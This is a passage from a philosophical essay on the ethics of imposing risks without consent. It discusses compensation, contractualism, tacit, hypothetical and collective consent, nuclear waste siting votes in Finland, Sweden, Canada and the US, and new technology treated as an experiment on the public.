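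The argument assumes that the promise of compensation is certain to be kept. But nobody can compensate a dead person, and an accident that leaves a company owing compensation may also bankrupt it. In those cases the people at risk have received much less than McCarthy supposes. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* also challenges the argument's starting point by rejecting the popular view that anyone who permissibly infringes a right thereby owes compensation.

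Holm objects that McCarthy has not escaped the paralysis. He compares the Natural Lottery Rule to wanting to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. If every exposure to risk infringes a right, and every infringement calls for compensation, the thousands who escape injury seem to have a claim as well. Compensating all of them whenever someone drives a car or makes toast would bring ordinary life to a halt. Holm concludes that the threshold and compensation strategies both fail unless someone can give a principled account of which level of risk matters.

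A defender of McCarthy could reply that a reliable guarantee has value, as anyone who buys insurance would agree. That is a fair reply where the losses are financial and the payer is solvent. It is weaker in the sleeper's case, because the housemate would have wronged her just as much if he had taken out a generous policy in her favour before he pulled the trigger.

### Comparing prospects before anyone knows the outcome

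Contractualists can avoid the search for a threshold by comparing what each person stands to gain and lose. They disagree about when to make the comparison. Ex ante contractualists look at people's prospects before the outcome is known and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists look at the harms that people actually suffer.

Suppose a virus will leave each of a million children deaf in one ear. A vaccine would prevent this, but each child who receives it has a one in a million chance of dying from it. Before the vaccinations start, every child's prospects are better with the vaccine, because avoiding certain partial deafness is worth a one in a million chance of death. An ex ante contractualist therefore approves the programme. Afterwards, one child has probably died, and no other child has avoided anything worse than deafness in one ear. An ex post contractualist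 who compares people one at a time has to give the dead child's complaint priority and so reject the vaccine.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view by considering the children one at a time. Each child's parents, thinking only of her interests, could reasonably choose the vaccine. If each of the million vaccinations is justifiable to the child who gets it, it is hard to see how carrying out all of them together could be wrong. Frick's argument also permits many ordinary activities, such as building a bridge or running an airline, that will very probably kill someone eventually and that a strict ex post view seems to forbid.

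Critics can reject the step from vaccinating one child to vaccinating a million. The parents of one child can expect that nobody will die, but a health minister who approves a million vaccinations has to justify a policy that will probably cause a death.

The problem is harder when a death is certain. Imagine that exactly one of the million children has a gene that makes the vaccine fatal, that no test can find it, and that the only way to deliver the vaccine is through the water supply. On the evidence available, each child's chance of death is still 1 in a million, so the programme is still acceptable on the ex ante view. If a doctor then discovers that the child with the gene is called Anna, the programme becomes unacceptable, because nobody could justify killing Anna to save other children's hearing, even though the only change is that people know who she is. The minister would also have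 an uncomfortable reason to avoid finding out who she is.

Frick accepts that a policy may be justifiable even when it is certain that someone will die, provided nobody can tell who. But he holds that planners could not draw a child's name at random and then experiment on her for everyone's benefit, even if the draw improved each child's prospects, because once they had her name they could not justify the experiment to her. This restriction rules out some of the worst abuses, but it does not help Anna if nobody identifies her before the vaccine kills her.

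Frick could best reply that ignorance also affects what people can justify in ordinary life. If Anna's parents had known only what the minister knew, they would have chosen the vaccine for her. But this reply works only if the ignorance is genuine and the minister has made a serious effort to end it. If a cheap test would identify Anna, she can complain that the minister chose not to identify her.

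Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, seeks a middle position that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This gives Anna's death some weight without ignoring the risks the other children faced. However, neither kind of contractualist can easily explain what is wrong with low-risk roulette. As Smith points out, an ex ante contractualist measures risk by probability, so a sleeper with a 1 in 600,000 chance of death has only a very weak complaint.

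### Risks that people exchange

Hansson starts from a general right against imposed risk. He argues that others may override it if and only if the risk belongs to a wider social system of risk-taking from which the exposed person herself benefits. People on the road endanger one another, but all of them can get to work. Similarly, people gain nothing from a neighbour's slice of toast, but they benefit from being allowed to use a toaster themselves. Roulette belongs to no such system, and a sleeper gains nothing from living in a house where people play it. This separates the game from the toaster without relying on a probability threshold.

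Hansson also requires the system to benefit each person at risk, a condition that a simple total of costs and benefits does not impose. James reaches a similar conclusion about dangers that build up from many people's innocent actions. According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), he thinks fairness requires reasonable precautions that leave each person at risk with favourable expectations.

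Whether the rancher's case meets Hansson's criterion depends on how widely the "system" is defined. If it covers only rocket launches, she fares badly, since she bears the danger while passengers and companies enjoy the benefits. If it covers the economy that gives her satellite forecasts and a telephone signal, she may fare well. A company will prefer the wider definition and the rancher the narrower one, and Hansson's criterion does not by itself settle which to use. A person who cannot drive has a similar complaint about roads, though she benefits from the buses and ambulances that use them.

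An exchange can also benefit someone and still be unfair. Someone with no other source of clean water may gain from a deal with the company that polluted her well. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore propose the further condition that the system must not involve domination. They suggest giving the people at risk a part in the decision, with a real chance to contest it and to hold those responsible to account. This would bring Hansson's criterion closer to consent without giving every individual the veto that would bring back the paralysis.

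### If consent matters only through its effects

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, avoid the paralysis problem because they don't start with a right against risk. They compare an activity's expected harms with its expected benefits. On this view, it is clearly wrong to impose a one in six chance of death on someone for a moment's fun. Counting only actual results would imply that pulling the trigger was not wrong if the gun didn't fire, which is a reason to count expected results instead. But the view also implies that roulette with enough revolvers to make the chance of death tiny would be no worse than making toast, apart from the fear and bad habits it might encourage, and many people find that hard to believe.

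Consent is still useful to a consequentialist. People often know things about their own health and circumstances that a planner doesn't, so asking them produces better decisions. Asking also reduces fear and resentment, and a company that needs permission has a reason to make its product safer. But if the same benefits were available without asking, a consequentialist would see no loss in leaving people out. Barbara Fried, whom Maheshwari quotes, argues that rival theories will struggle to avoid the consequentialist conclusion that risky conduct is wrong because of the harm it may lead to.

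Fried is right that no plausible theory can ignore the size of the danger, but it doesn't follow that adding up harms and benefits is enough. Suppose a power station gives each of 1,000 villagers a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year, and saves each of ten million households $10 a year. That is one expected death every ten years, against savings of $100 million a year. A consequentialist would very probably approve. An ex ante contractualist would compare one villager's risk with one customer's $10 saving, and would find it hard to tell the villager that her risk matters less.

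The company could pay every villager $10,000 a year and spend only a tenth of the savings. If that left each of them better off overall, Hansson could accept the power station, and a contractualist could justify it to most of them. Some villagers might still refuse the money and want the station closed. A consequentialist would count their refusal as one more thing to weigh against the station. For Maheshwari and Nyholm, it matters whether the villagers have any power to contest the decision, even if the company has calculated their interests correctly.

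## Whether a whole population can consent

A village cannot sign a consent form as an individual can. If some of the people near a proposed power station accept the company's money and others refuse, the company can build only by overriding those who refused, unless the village can somehow consent as a whole.

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) examined consent to centralised decisions, such as a regulator's choice of one safety limit for an entire country. He thought the consent of the people at risk was the most promising way to justify such decisions, and doubted that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency would settle how safe is safe enough. Because nobody can get actual consent from so many people, he looked at other kinds of consent and what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial.

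The more a form of consent can permit, the more controversial it is. Signed consent covers only what the signer agreed to, but an appeal to what any reasonable person would accept could permit almost anything, even if the people at risk have never heard of it.

### Consent by staying or buying

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison while awaiting execution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, one of his reasons is that his long residence in Athens shows he has agreed to obey its laws. The English philosopher John Locke developed this idea of tacit consent. His *Second Treatise of Government* argues that nobody can be subject to political power without consenting to it. Most people never expressly consent, but Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents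 to obey its government.

Tacit consent, as Locke described it, has a narrow scope. It lasts only while the person stays in the territory, and it does not make him a member of the society, which Locke thought required an express promise. It is also consent to obey the law. A traveller on the highway may have to respect a government's licence for a chemical works, but he has not given its owners permission to endanger him.

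In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that staying in a country does not by itself show consent to its government. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he would drown if he left. Hume also argued that conduct can imply consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. His best example of real tacit consent was a foreigner who learns about a country's laws before deciding to settle there.

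Some philosophers still defend the older view. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, replies to critics who say that residents' supposed consent is seldom intentional, informed or voluntary. Most political philosophers side with the critics, partly because of a 1976 article by A. John Simmons, who asked when silence really does count as consent. In his example, a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will take place on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has consented. A web summary, *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, gives his conditions:

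- It is clear that consent is called for, and the person knows this.
- There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Simmons concluded that few citizens, if any, have tacitly consented to their governments. The conditions also help to test the claim that people who use a product have accepted its risks. Suppose a woman buys a garden pesticide with a clear warning on the label. She could easily have put it back on the shelf, so it is fair to say that she accepts the risk of getting some on her hands. But the factory that makes it could also leak and poison the valley where she lives. Nobody asked her about that risk or gave her a set period in which to object. She would face it even if she stopped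 buying the pesticide, as does her neighbour, who has never bought any. By Hume's test, then, her purchase can't show that she accepts the danger from the factory.

A company could put the factory's risk into the small print. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, argues against Simmons that people can sometimes consent without meaning to. In his example, a board member is daydreaming and misses the chairman's question. Edward thinks the man may still have consented, since missing it was his own fault. The same might be true of a customer who skips a short, plain notice, but it is less plausible for one who skips forty pages of terms, since few people could be expected to read them.

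### What people would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. Doctors seem to rely on it when they give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would surely agree if she were awake. A government might similarly argue that its citizens would accept a new technology if they understood the benefits.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of an actual one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the objection to consent. Consenting is the use of a power, and someone who only would have consented has not used it.

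Enoch also discusses the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons people would have for consenting. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live, and that already seems a good enough reason to give it to her. Likewise, if citizens would accept a dam because it prevents floods, the government can defend the dam on that ground, and it seems not to need the further claim that they would have consented.

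He answers that hypothetical consent sometimes matters because it respects a person's deepest commitments. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he panics at needles and wishes he didn't. Treating the anxious man causes no serious problem, but treating the Christian Scientist goes against something central to who she is, even if the doctor thinks her religion is mistaken. The fact that she would have refused therefore gives the doctor a reason against treating her that her medical interests do not.

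But people also care about having the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. If he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for his health, no deep commitment of his is at stake. The decision is still his, even if he would have chosen differently after reading more about blood pressure. Enoch thinks political authority is largely about sovereignty, which a dictator denies people even if he governs in line with their deepest commitments. He therefore calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

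A well-run survey of people's values might help a government choose a dam that suits them, and would be better than guessing, but it does not seem to give the government their permission. A population also has no single set of deep commitments to consult, and planners who imagine what a hypothetical citizen would want usually conclude that the citizen would want what they have already planned. Ex ante contractualists ask a related question, whether each person could reasonably reject a risk given her prospects, but they can answer it without claiming that she has consented.

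A different approach is to deny that refusing always counts. Estlund, in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, points out that people have some duties they never agreed to, such as helping someone in need, and that consent given under duress may be null. He suggests that a refusal can also be null when the person had a duty to agree. If a crew member at a crash site tells an unhurt passenger to help carry the wounded, the passenger can't escape the duty by saying that he never accepted her authority. This argument could justify some emergency measures, such as quarantine. To justify imposing the risks of a new commercial technology this way, a company would have to show that people do wrong by declining them, which is much harder than showing that they might benefit from accepting them.

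### What a majority can bind people to

Governments mostly rely on collective authorisation, in which a group approves a risk through its decision procedure and the approval binds members who disagree. Locke gave the classic defence, arguing that everyone who consents to join a community thereby agrees to accept the majority's decisions. Otherwise, he argued, the community could never act, because illness, business and differences of opinion make unanimity "next to impossible". O'Neill's proposal that people consent first to a system and then to particular acts within it has a similar structure.

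The first step is the weak one, since hardly anyone has joined a state in this way. Hume also wrote that when England changed its king in 1688, a majority of 700 men decided the matter for nearly ten million people. Most of them may have been content with the result, but they had no choice in it.

Voters today have more say, but less than patients do. In his blog post *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that a patient must know something about her options before her consent counts, while a voter need not know who the other candidate is. He finds this puzzling, because a vote affects other people and so might seem to need a higher standard than a decision about one's own body. Voters also choose between candidates who each offer a bundle of policies, and seldom vote separately on any one risk.

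One defence of majority rule is that majorities are often right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this defence to the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is 45 per cent, the majority will be wrong just as often. With a new technology, nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and people who follow the same news do not judge independently. Even if a majority is right about a risk, that does not give it permission to impose the risk on others.

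Majority rule is easier to defend as a fair way to make decisions that bind a divided community than as a form of consent. On this view, people who lose a fair vote must still abide by the result. If a parliament licenses a dam, a resident who opposed it must pay her taxes and may not sabotage the dam. But she has not authorised it in the way a patient authorises surgery. She can campaign to have the licence withdrawn, and she keeps her claim to compensation if the dam floods her house.

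A majority's power also has limits. In Locke's account, people give the community only the power it needs for the purposes that led them to unite, which include living safely and keeping their property. That power doesn't seem to include risking everyone else's lives for a modest gain. Locke also allowed a community to require more than a simple majority, and it has good reason to do so when a decision could kill many people or can't be reversed.

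### Hansson's case against asking groups

Writers on engineering ethics and land use have suggested that informed consent, which protects patients, could be extended to people living near a dam or a factory. Hansson rejected the idea in 2006, arguing that informed consent suits decisions about individuals and fails when a group has to decide together. He still thought it might apply to a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

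One of his reasons is that nobody can identify exactly whose consent is needed. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but a company planning a chemical works doesn't know how far a leak would spread, who will be driving past, or who will move to the area next year. Any circle it draws on a map will leave out some people in danger and include others who are safe. This difficulty shrinks as the danger grows, because if a technology could kill anybody on Earth, the people whose consent is needed include everyone alive.

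Consent also gives each person a veto, which Hansson thought unrealistic for a large project. Suppose each person independently has probability *q* of refusing. The chance that all *n* people agree is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls very quickly:

| People asked | If 1 in 100 would refuse | If 1 in 1,000 would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 37% |
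| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 1 in 22,000 |

If 8 billion people decided independently and were equally likely to refuse, each person's chance of refusing could be no more than about 1 in 11.5 billion for there to be an even chance that everyone would consent. In practice, people influence one another, so a village whose residents talk to each other may agree more often than this calculation predicts. But giving everyone a veto also encourages people to hold out. Someone who would happily live beside a dam can refuse until the company building it pays her more than her neighbours.

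A veto can expose people to risks without their consent. If one farmer blocks a flood barrier, for example, his neighbours remain exposed to floods.

Defenders of collective consent can reply that people's power over a decision should depend on what they stand to lose. A family living directly below a proposed dam might have a veto, while a town that would only lose a view might have a vote. This is a sensible way to handle many local projects, though someone has to measure the stakes. It doesn't help with a technology that might kill everyone, because everyone would get a veto.

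Hansson's main objection was that asking for consent treats the public as people who accept or reject a finished proposal. By the time a company asks residents about an incinerator, it has already decided to burn the rubbish and chosen the furnace and the site. Residents might have preferred to recycle more, but nobody has offered them that option. Hansson wanted people to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

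This is a serious objection to asking people late, but less of an objection to giving them the power to refuse. Participation and a right to refuse work better together than either does alone, because a company that needs a town's agreement has a reason to find out what the town wants before it designs anything. If the company only has to hold a public meeting, it can ignore what people say and build the incinerator anyway.

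### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Several governments have tried something close to collective consent when looking for places to bury spent nuclear fuel. The fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the usual plan is to seal it in canisters in rock hundreds of metres underground.

In Finland, the host municipality could veto the repository for spent nuclear fuel. Posiva, the company responsible for the repository, studied four places in detail and judged all of them suitable, according to its *Selecting the Site*. Local support was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, and Posiva chose Eurajoki, which had more land reserved and already held most of the fuel. The municipal council approved the plan by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. Parliament ratified it the next year by 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent and one abstaining, according to Nuclear Engineering International's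 *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

Eurajoki was an unusual town. Jalonen (2014) lists reasons for the council's decision, including that residents were used to nuclear plants, had benefited from them and had come to trust them, and that the repository offered jobs.

In the early 1990s, Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in the country looking for volunteers, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007). Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed studies but then voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB left and concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. One of them, Östhammar, approved the repository in October 2020, with 38 council members in favour, 7 against and 3 abstaining, according to NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans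 paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020).

Östhammar could have vetoed the plan, although a narrow exception in Swedish law lets the government override a veto on a nuclear waste site of great national importance. In repeated polls, between 70 and 80 per cent of residents had supported the repository. But *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, an environmental group critical of the plan, notes that the town relies heavily on nuclear jobs, that SKB had paid for local sport and culture, and that SKB and the town had agreed on compensation if the project went ahead. None of this makes the vote involuntary by Miller and Wertheimer's test, since SKB's offer took nothing away from the town, but Östhammar would have lost more by refusing than Malå did.

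MKG had a stronger complaint about information. SKB had recently reported results from a 20-year experiment on the copper it planned to use for its canisters, and MKG said they showed extensive corrosion. The national regulator was still reviewing the results when the council voted, and the government had not yet asked for the council's answer. The results did not stop the project, which the government licensed in January 2022, but the council could not have known that at the time. Waiting for the review would have done little harm and made the council's consent better informed.

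Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) promised in 2010 to build only where it found "informed and willing hosts". NWMO's *The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository* (2024) reports that 22 communities came forward to learn more. By 2020, two areas in Ontario remained. The township of Ignace, in one of those areas, held a poll in April 2024 open to residents aged 16 and over. Food Industry Network's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation votes to move forward* reports that nearly 78 per cent voted in favour, with 660 of 1,035 eligible voters taking part.

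The vote in the other area, South Bruce, was much closer. Residents backed the project by 1,604 votes to 1,526 on a turnout of 69 per cent, according to ANS's *South Bruce votes yes on hosting Canadian repository*. If 40 yes voters had voted no, the project would have been rejected. The vote was a fair way for South Bruce to decide, but it is hard to describe such a close result as the whole community's consent. In November 2024 the NWMO chose the Ignace area instead.

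In the United States, Congress decided in 1987 to study only one site for a nuclear waste repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. The law let the state object, but Congress could override the objection by a simple majority. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, formally objected in April 2002. The House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 to override him, and the Senate voted 60 to 39 to proceed with the override.

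| Place | Decision | Could local people stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Council approved, 20 to 7 | Yes |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Council approved, 38 to 7 | Yes, with a narrow exception |
| Ignace, Canada | Nearly 78% in favour | Yes, under the NWMO's commitment |
| South Bruce, Canada | Residents approved, 1,604 to 1,526 | Yes, under the NWMO's commitment |
| Nevada, United States | Governor objected | No, Congress overrode him |

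The American decision was democratic, since elected representatives of the whole country authorised the site by large majorities. If a nation's collective authorisation is enough, Nevadans had no further grounds for complaint. They could reply that most of the people represented by that majority would never live near the waste. A majority vote is easier to accept as fair when the voters share the danger, as they did in Ignace.

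Nevada kept fighting the project in court and in Congress. The government tried to withdraw its licence application in 2010, funding stopped soon afterwards, and no waste has gone to Yucca Mountain. Supporters of voluntary siting often cite the contrast with Finland. The contrast is suggestive, but the American project also faced disputed geology and opposition from a powerful Nevada senator, so a handful of cases can't show that asking first explains the different outcomes.

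### Free, prior and informed consent

The Nuclear Waste Management Organization needed agreement from the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation as well as from Ignace, because the site lies in the Nation's traditional territory. International standards give Indigenous peoples a claim that other communities lack. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, calls for their free, prior and informed consent to various decisions that affect them. "Free" means without coercion, and "prior" means before the government approves the project. A people gives this consent collectively, through its own institutions, so an individual member has no veto.

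For most projects on Indigenous land, the Declaration tells states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about what should happen if the people refuse. It is firmer about hazardous waste, telling states to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of it on Indigenous land without consent. The case for this protection rests on self-determination and on a long history of governments taking Indigenous land and putting hazards on it. The Western Shoshone, for instance, claim Yucca Mountain under an 1863 treaty.

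Members of the Wabigoon Lake nation voted yes in November 2024. Sarnia News Today's *Wabigoon Lake backs nuclear waste project* (2024) quotes the nation's statement that the vote "does not signify approval of the project". It meant only that the nation was willing to start detailed environmental and technical studies, much as a patient consents to tests before she decides about an operation. The NWMO also accepted that the nation would run its own assessment, set conditions and hold the organisation to them. This partly answers Hansson's complaint, since the nation is helping to shape the project and has not simply accepted a finished plan.

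That arrangement came under strain in 2026. *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* (Law, 2026) reports that the federal government may give the $26 billion repository a special status that would streamline federal approvals. The opposition group We the Nuclear Free North argues in *Canada* (2026) that this would guarantee approval whatever the evidence on safety. *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (NetNewsLedger, 2026) reports that, as of early November, the government had not made a final decision and federal regulators were still reviewing the project. If the group is right, the change would affect consent, because people who agree to further study on the understanding that regulators can still say no have not agreed to a project that regulators must approve.

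Courts may also give Indigenous consent less force than the Declaration suggests. Another First Nation, Kebaowek, challenged a separate radioactive waste facility near Chalk River, also in Ontario. ANS's *Canada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal upheld the site's approval and ruled that the nuclear regulator had no expanded duty to consult Kebaowek. Kebaowek had no equivalent of the NWMO's promise to look for willing hosts, which largely gave the Wabigoon Lake nation its power to refuse.

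### Why global risks are different

Eurajoki and Ignace could give a meaningful answer partly because it was fairly clear who should be asked. Even there, people disputed the boundary. The nearby city of Dryden had no vote on the Ignace site, and in October 2026 its council resolved to oppose the special status. The trucks or trains carrying the fuel will also pass through many other towns. The risks from a pandemic that escapes from a laboratory, or an AI system that its makers cannot control, aren't confined to any town that could vote on them.

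Consent also requires that people who refuse a risk can avoid it. When the Swedish municipality of Malå refused to host a nuclear waste repository, the developer, SKB, left, and Malå avoided the risk. SKB could still look for a site where people were willing to host the repository. But a country that bans a dangerous kind of research can still be harmed by an accident in a country that allows it. If an accident could harm the whole world, no site would limit the risk to people who had accepted it.

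The towns also had time to decide. Canada's search for a site lasted fourteen years, during which residents could question engineers, change their minds and elect new councils. Digital technologies can reach most countries within days of release. A developer could choose to wait, but may see little point while rivals are free to go ahead.

Finally, the waste companies could offer something in return. On top of the jobs, the NWMO is investing 50 million Canadian dollars in a new centre in Ignace, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). A company can afford to pay a town of about a thousand voters, and the voters can decide whether the offer is good enough. No company could offer every person on Earth a comparable sum, or pay anyone after a catastrophe that had destroyed the economy.

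### People without a vote

According to Posiva, Finland originally intended to dispose of its spent fuel "abroad", and one of its two nuclear companies sent fuel to the Soviet Union and later Russia. A law that came into force in 1994 ended this by requiring Finnish nuclear waste to stay in Finland. Until then, Finnish voters could pass part of the danger to people who could not vote in Finland, and no Finnish majority, however large, could have consented on those people's behalf.

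In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group that makes a decision. *The Boundary Problem* describes two common answers. One gives a say to everyone a decision affects, and the other to everyone subject to it. Finland's decision affected Russians living near the Finnish fuel, but they were not subject to Finnish law, so only the first answer includes them. That answer fits risk better, but it would require a new electorate for every decision, and somebody would have to decide who was affected enough to join. A vote can't settle this, because people would first have to agree on who could vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem.

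Children live inside the boundary but have no vote. Ignace went further than most places by letting 16-year-olds take part, but younger children depended on their parents. Those parents may well have considered their children's interests, but they were free to vote for any reason, including the value of their houses. A parent who consents to a child's surgery has less freedom, because a doctor or a court can step in if the choice is plainly bad for the child. Locke argued that a father could not bind his children by any agreement, since a grown son is as free as his father was. Each person therefore had to consent on coming of age. That works in theory for membership of a state but not for a repository, because a woman who turns 18 beside one can move away but can't undo its construction.

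People who are not yet born can't consent, even tacitly. The Canadian repository has a planned timeline of 175 years, so most of the people who will live near it during that time do not yet exist. But leaving the fuel where it is would also put them at risk. Chief Clayton Wetelainen of the Wabigoon Lake nation gave this as a reason for taking part, saying that his people could not let the waste become "a burden for future generations". If every option exposes future people to some danger, their lack of consent can't be a reason to prefer one over another. Planners have to compare the dangers and ask who benefits. People alive today have used the electricity, so they have a duty to pay for making the waste safe.

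Nuclear waste already exists and has to be managed, but a society can avoid some other risks to future people by declining to create them. It can also prefer choices that later generations can reverse. Hume observed that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms, so each one grows up under its parents' arrangements and alters them gradually. A later parliament can take an afternoon to repeal the law that licensed a waste repository, but retrieving the canisters once the tunnels have been filled would take decades.

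## Testing new technology on people who did not volunteer

The residents of Eurajoki and Ignace could vote before anyone buried nuclear waste near them. Most new technologies reach the public without a vote, and often before anyone knows what harm they can do. Engineers catch some faults in laboratories and simulations, but these tests don't include distracted drivers, curious children or fraudsters. Some writers on engineering ethics therefore argue that releasing a new technology is an experiment on the people who live with it.

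### Deployment as an experiment

In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers need the public's informed consent, just as medical researchers need their subjects' consent. They reasoned that an engineer, like an experimenter, works with incomplete knowledge and can't be sure of the result.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years, but nobody has yet stored its waste for 10,000 years, so it is experimental only in that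 respect.

Better forecasting would help only up to a point. In 1980 David Collingridge described what van de Poel calls the control dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it easily. Van de Poel proposes introducing new technologies gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

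Drug companies already have to test their products before selling them. A 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions imagines Steve Jobs announcing a new cancer drug instead of the iPhone. Regulators would have required years of trials before anyone could buy the drug, although smartphones may have changed more lives than most drugs do.

If a product launch is an experiment whenever nobody can fully predict its effects, then every launch seems to be one, even that of a new flavour of crisps. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, accepts much of this and treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so that even a new bridge may be slightly experimental. That is sensible, but it means that calling a product experimental does little to determine how strict the controls should be. That depends on how much experience people have with the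 product and how bad the harm could be.

Other philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right label. According to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject, Hansson wants to distinguish scientific experiments from other kinds of observation, and Peter Kroes argues that "control" loses its usual meaning outside the laboratory. A drug trial has a protocol, somebody with the authority to stop it, and usually a comparison group, while a phone launch may have none of these. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, adds that an experiment aims at learning and that people can call it off.

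These are good reasons to think that many launches are poor experiments, but the people exposed still face unknown harm, with less chance that anyone will notice it. Comparing launches to experiments is more useful for deciding what companies owe the public than for describing what they do. A company that exposes people to unknown hazards should accept an experimenter's duties, whether or not it set out to learn anything.

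### Conditions that replace individual consent

Martin and Schinzinger knew that engineers often can't identify everyone a technology might harm. They proposed that engineers publicise the information a rational person would need, and that a group with similar interests and exposure then consent on everyone's behalf.

Van de Poel objects that if a group's consent must be unanimous, any member can block the project, and if a majority is enough, the result is no longer informed consent. He also points out that the information people need to give informed consent may not exist. This objection is weaker, since the first volunteers for a new drug also accept unknown side effects.

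He looked instead at the principles behind consent. He compared the Nuremberg Code with the Declaration of Helsinki, which doctors' organisations use for medical research, and with part of the American rules on human research. He then adapted their requirements into sixteen conditions for technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. Monitor the risks while protecting privacy. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. Contain the risks as far as is reasonable. Scale up deliberately. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. Do not undermine society's resilience. |
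| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people exposed. Get approval from democratically legitimised bodies. Let the people exposed influence the experiment. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit. Share hazards and benefits fairly. Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it. |

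The conditions on containment, monitoring and gradual growth are the most useful for people who cannot be asked for consent. A company can limit a trial to one district, for example, without identifying everyone who will pass through it.

Withdrawal is much harder. The owner of a Google Glass can take it off, but a stranger in the same café can avoid its camera only by leaving. People living beside a chemical works would have to move or get the plant closed. A right to withdraw from a shared danger comes close to the individual veto that van de Poel rejects. He allows stronger moral reasons to override any of the conditions, and they would probably override the withdrawal condition often. He also concedes that democratic approval could let a majority sacrifice a few people, so he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness.

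### Where research law stops

International law already forbids some experiments on people who have not agreed to them. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1966, bans torture and adds that "no one shall be subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation".

Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most of the world's governments have accepted, bans "medical or scientific experimentation" on people without their free consent. The word "scientific" extends the ban beyond medicine. But the treaty binds states, so someone with a complaint about a company would have to argue that their government had failed to protect them. They would also have to show that releasing a product counts as scientific experimentation, which the treaty doesn't define. The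 drafters had the Nazi experiments in mind, and the UN committee that interprets the treaty has paid most attention to people who can't validly consent, particularly prisoners.

American law is more precise. The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The rule mainly covers research that the federal government funds or conducts.

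When a company pays for its own test of a self-driving car, the Common Rule usually does not apply. A company with a federal grant can still argue that it is improving its product, not seeking generalizable knowledge. Even if the test counts as research, a woman crossing the road in front of the car is a bystander, not a human subject, if the engineers only want to know whether the car stops. Filming her is unlikely to change that, because she can hardly expect privacy on a public street. She might become a human subject if the engineers varied the car's signals to see how pedestrians reacted. The rule can therefore fail to protect her from a test that might kill her, even though it can protect her from researchers who study her behaviour.

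Researchers do not always need consent, even from people who count as human subjects. An ethics board can waive the requirement when the risk is minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and certain other conditions hold.

### Facebook's altered news feeds

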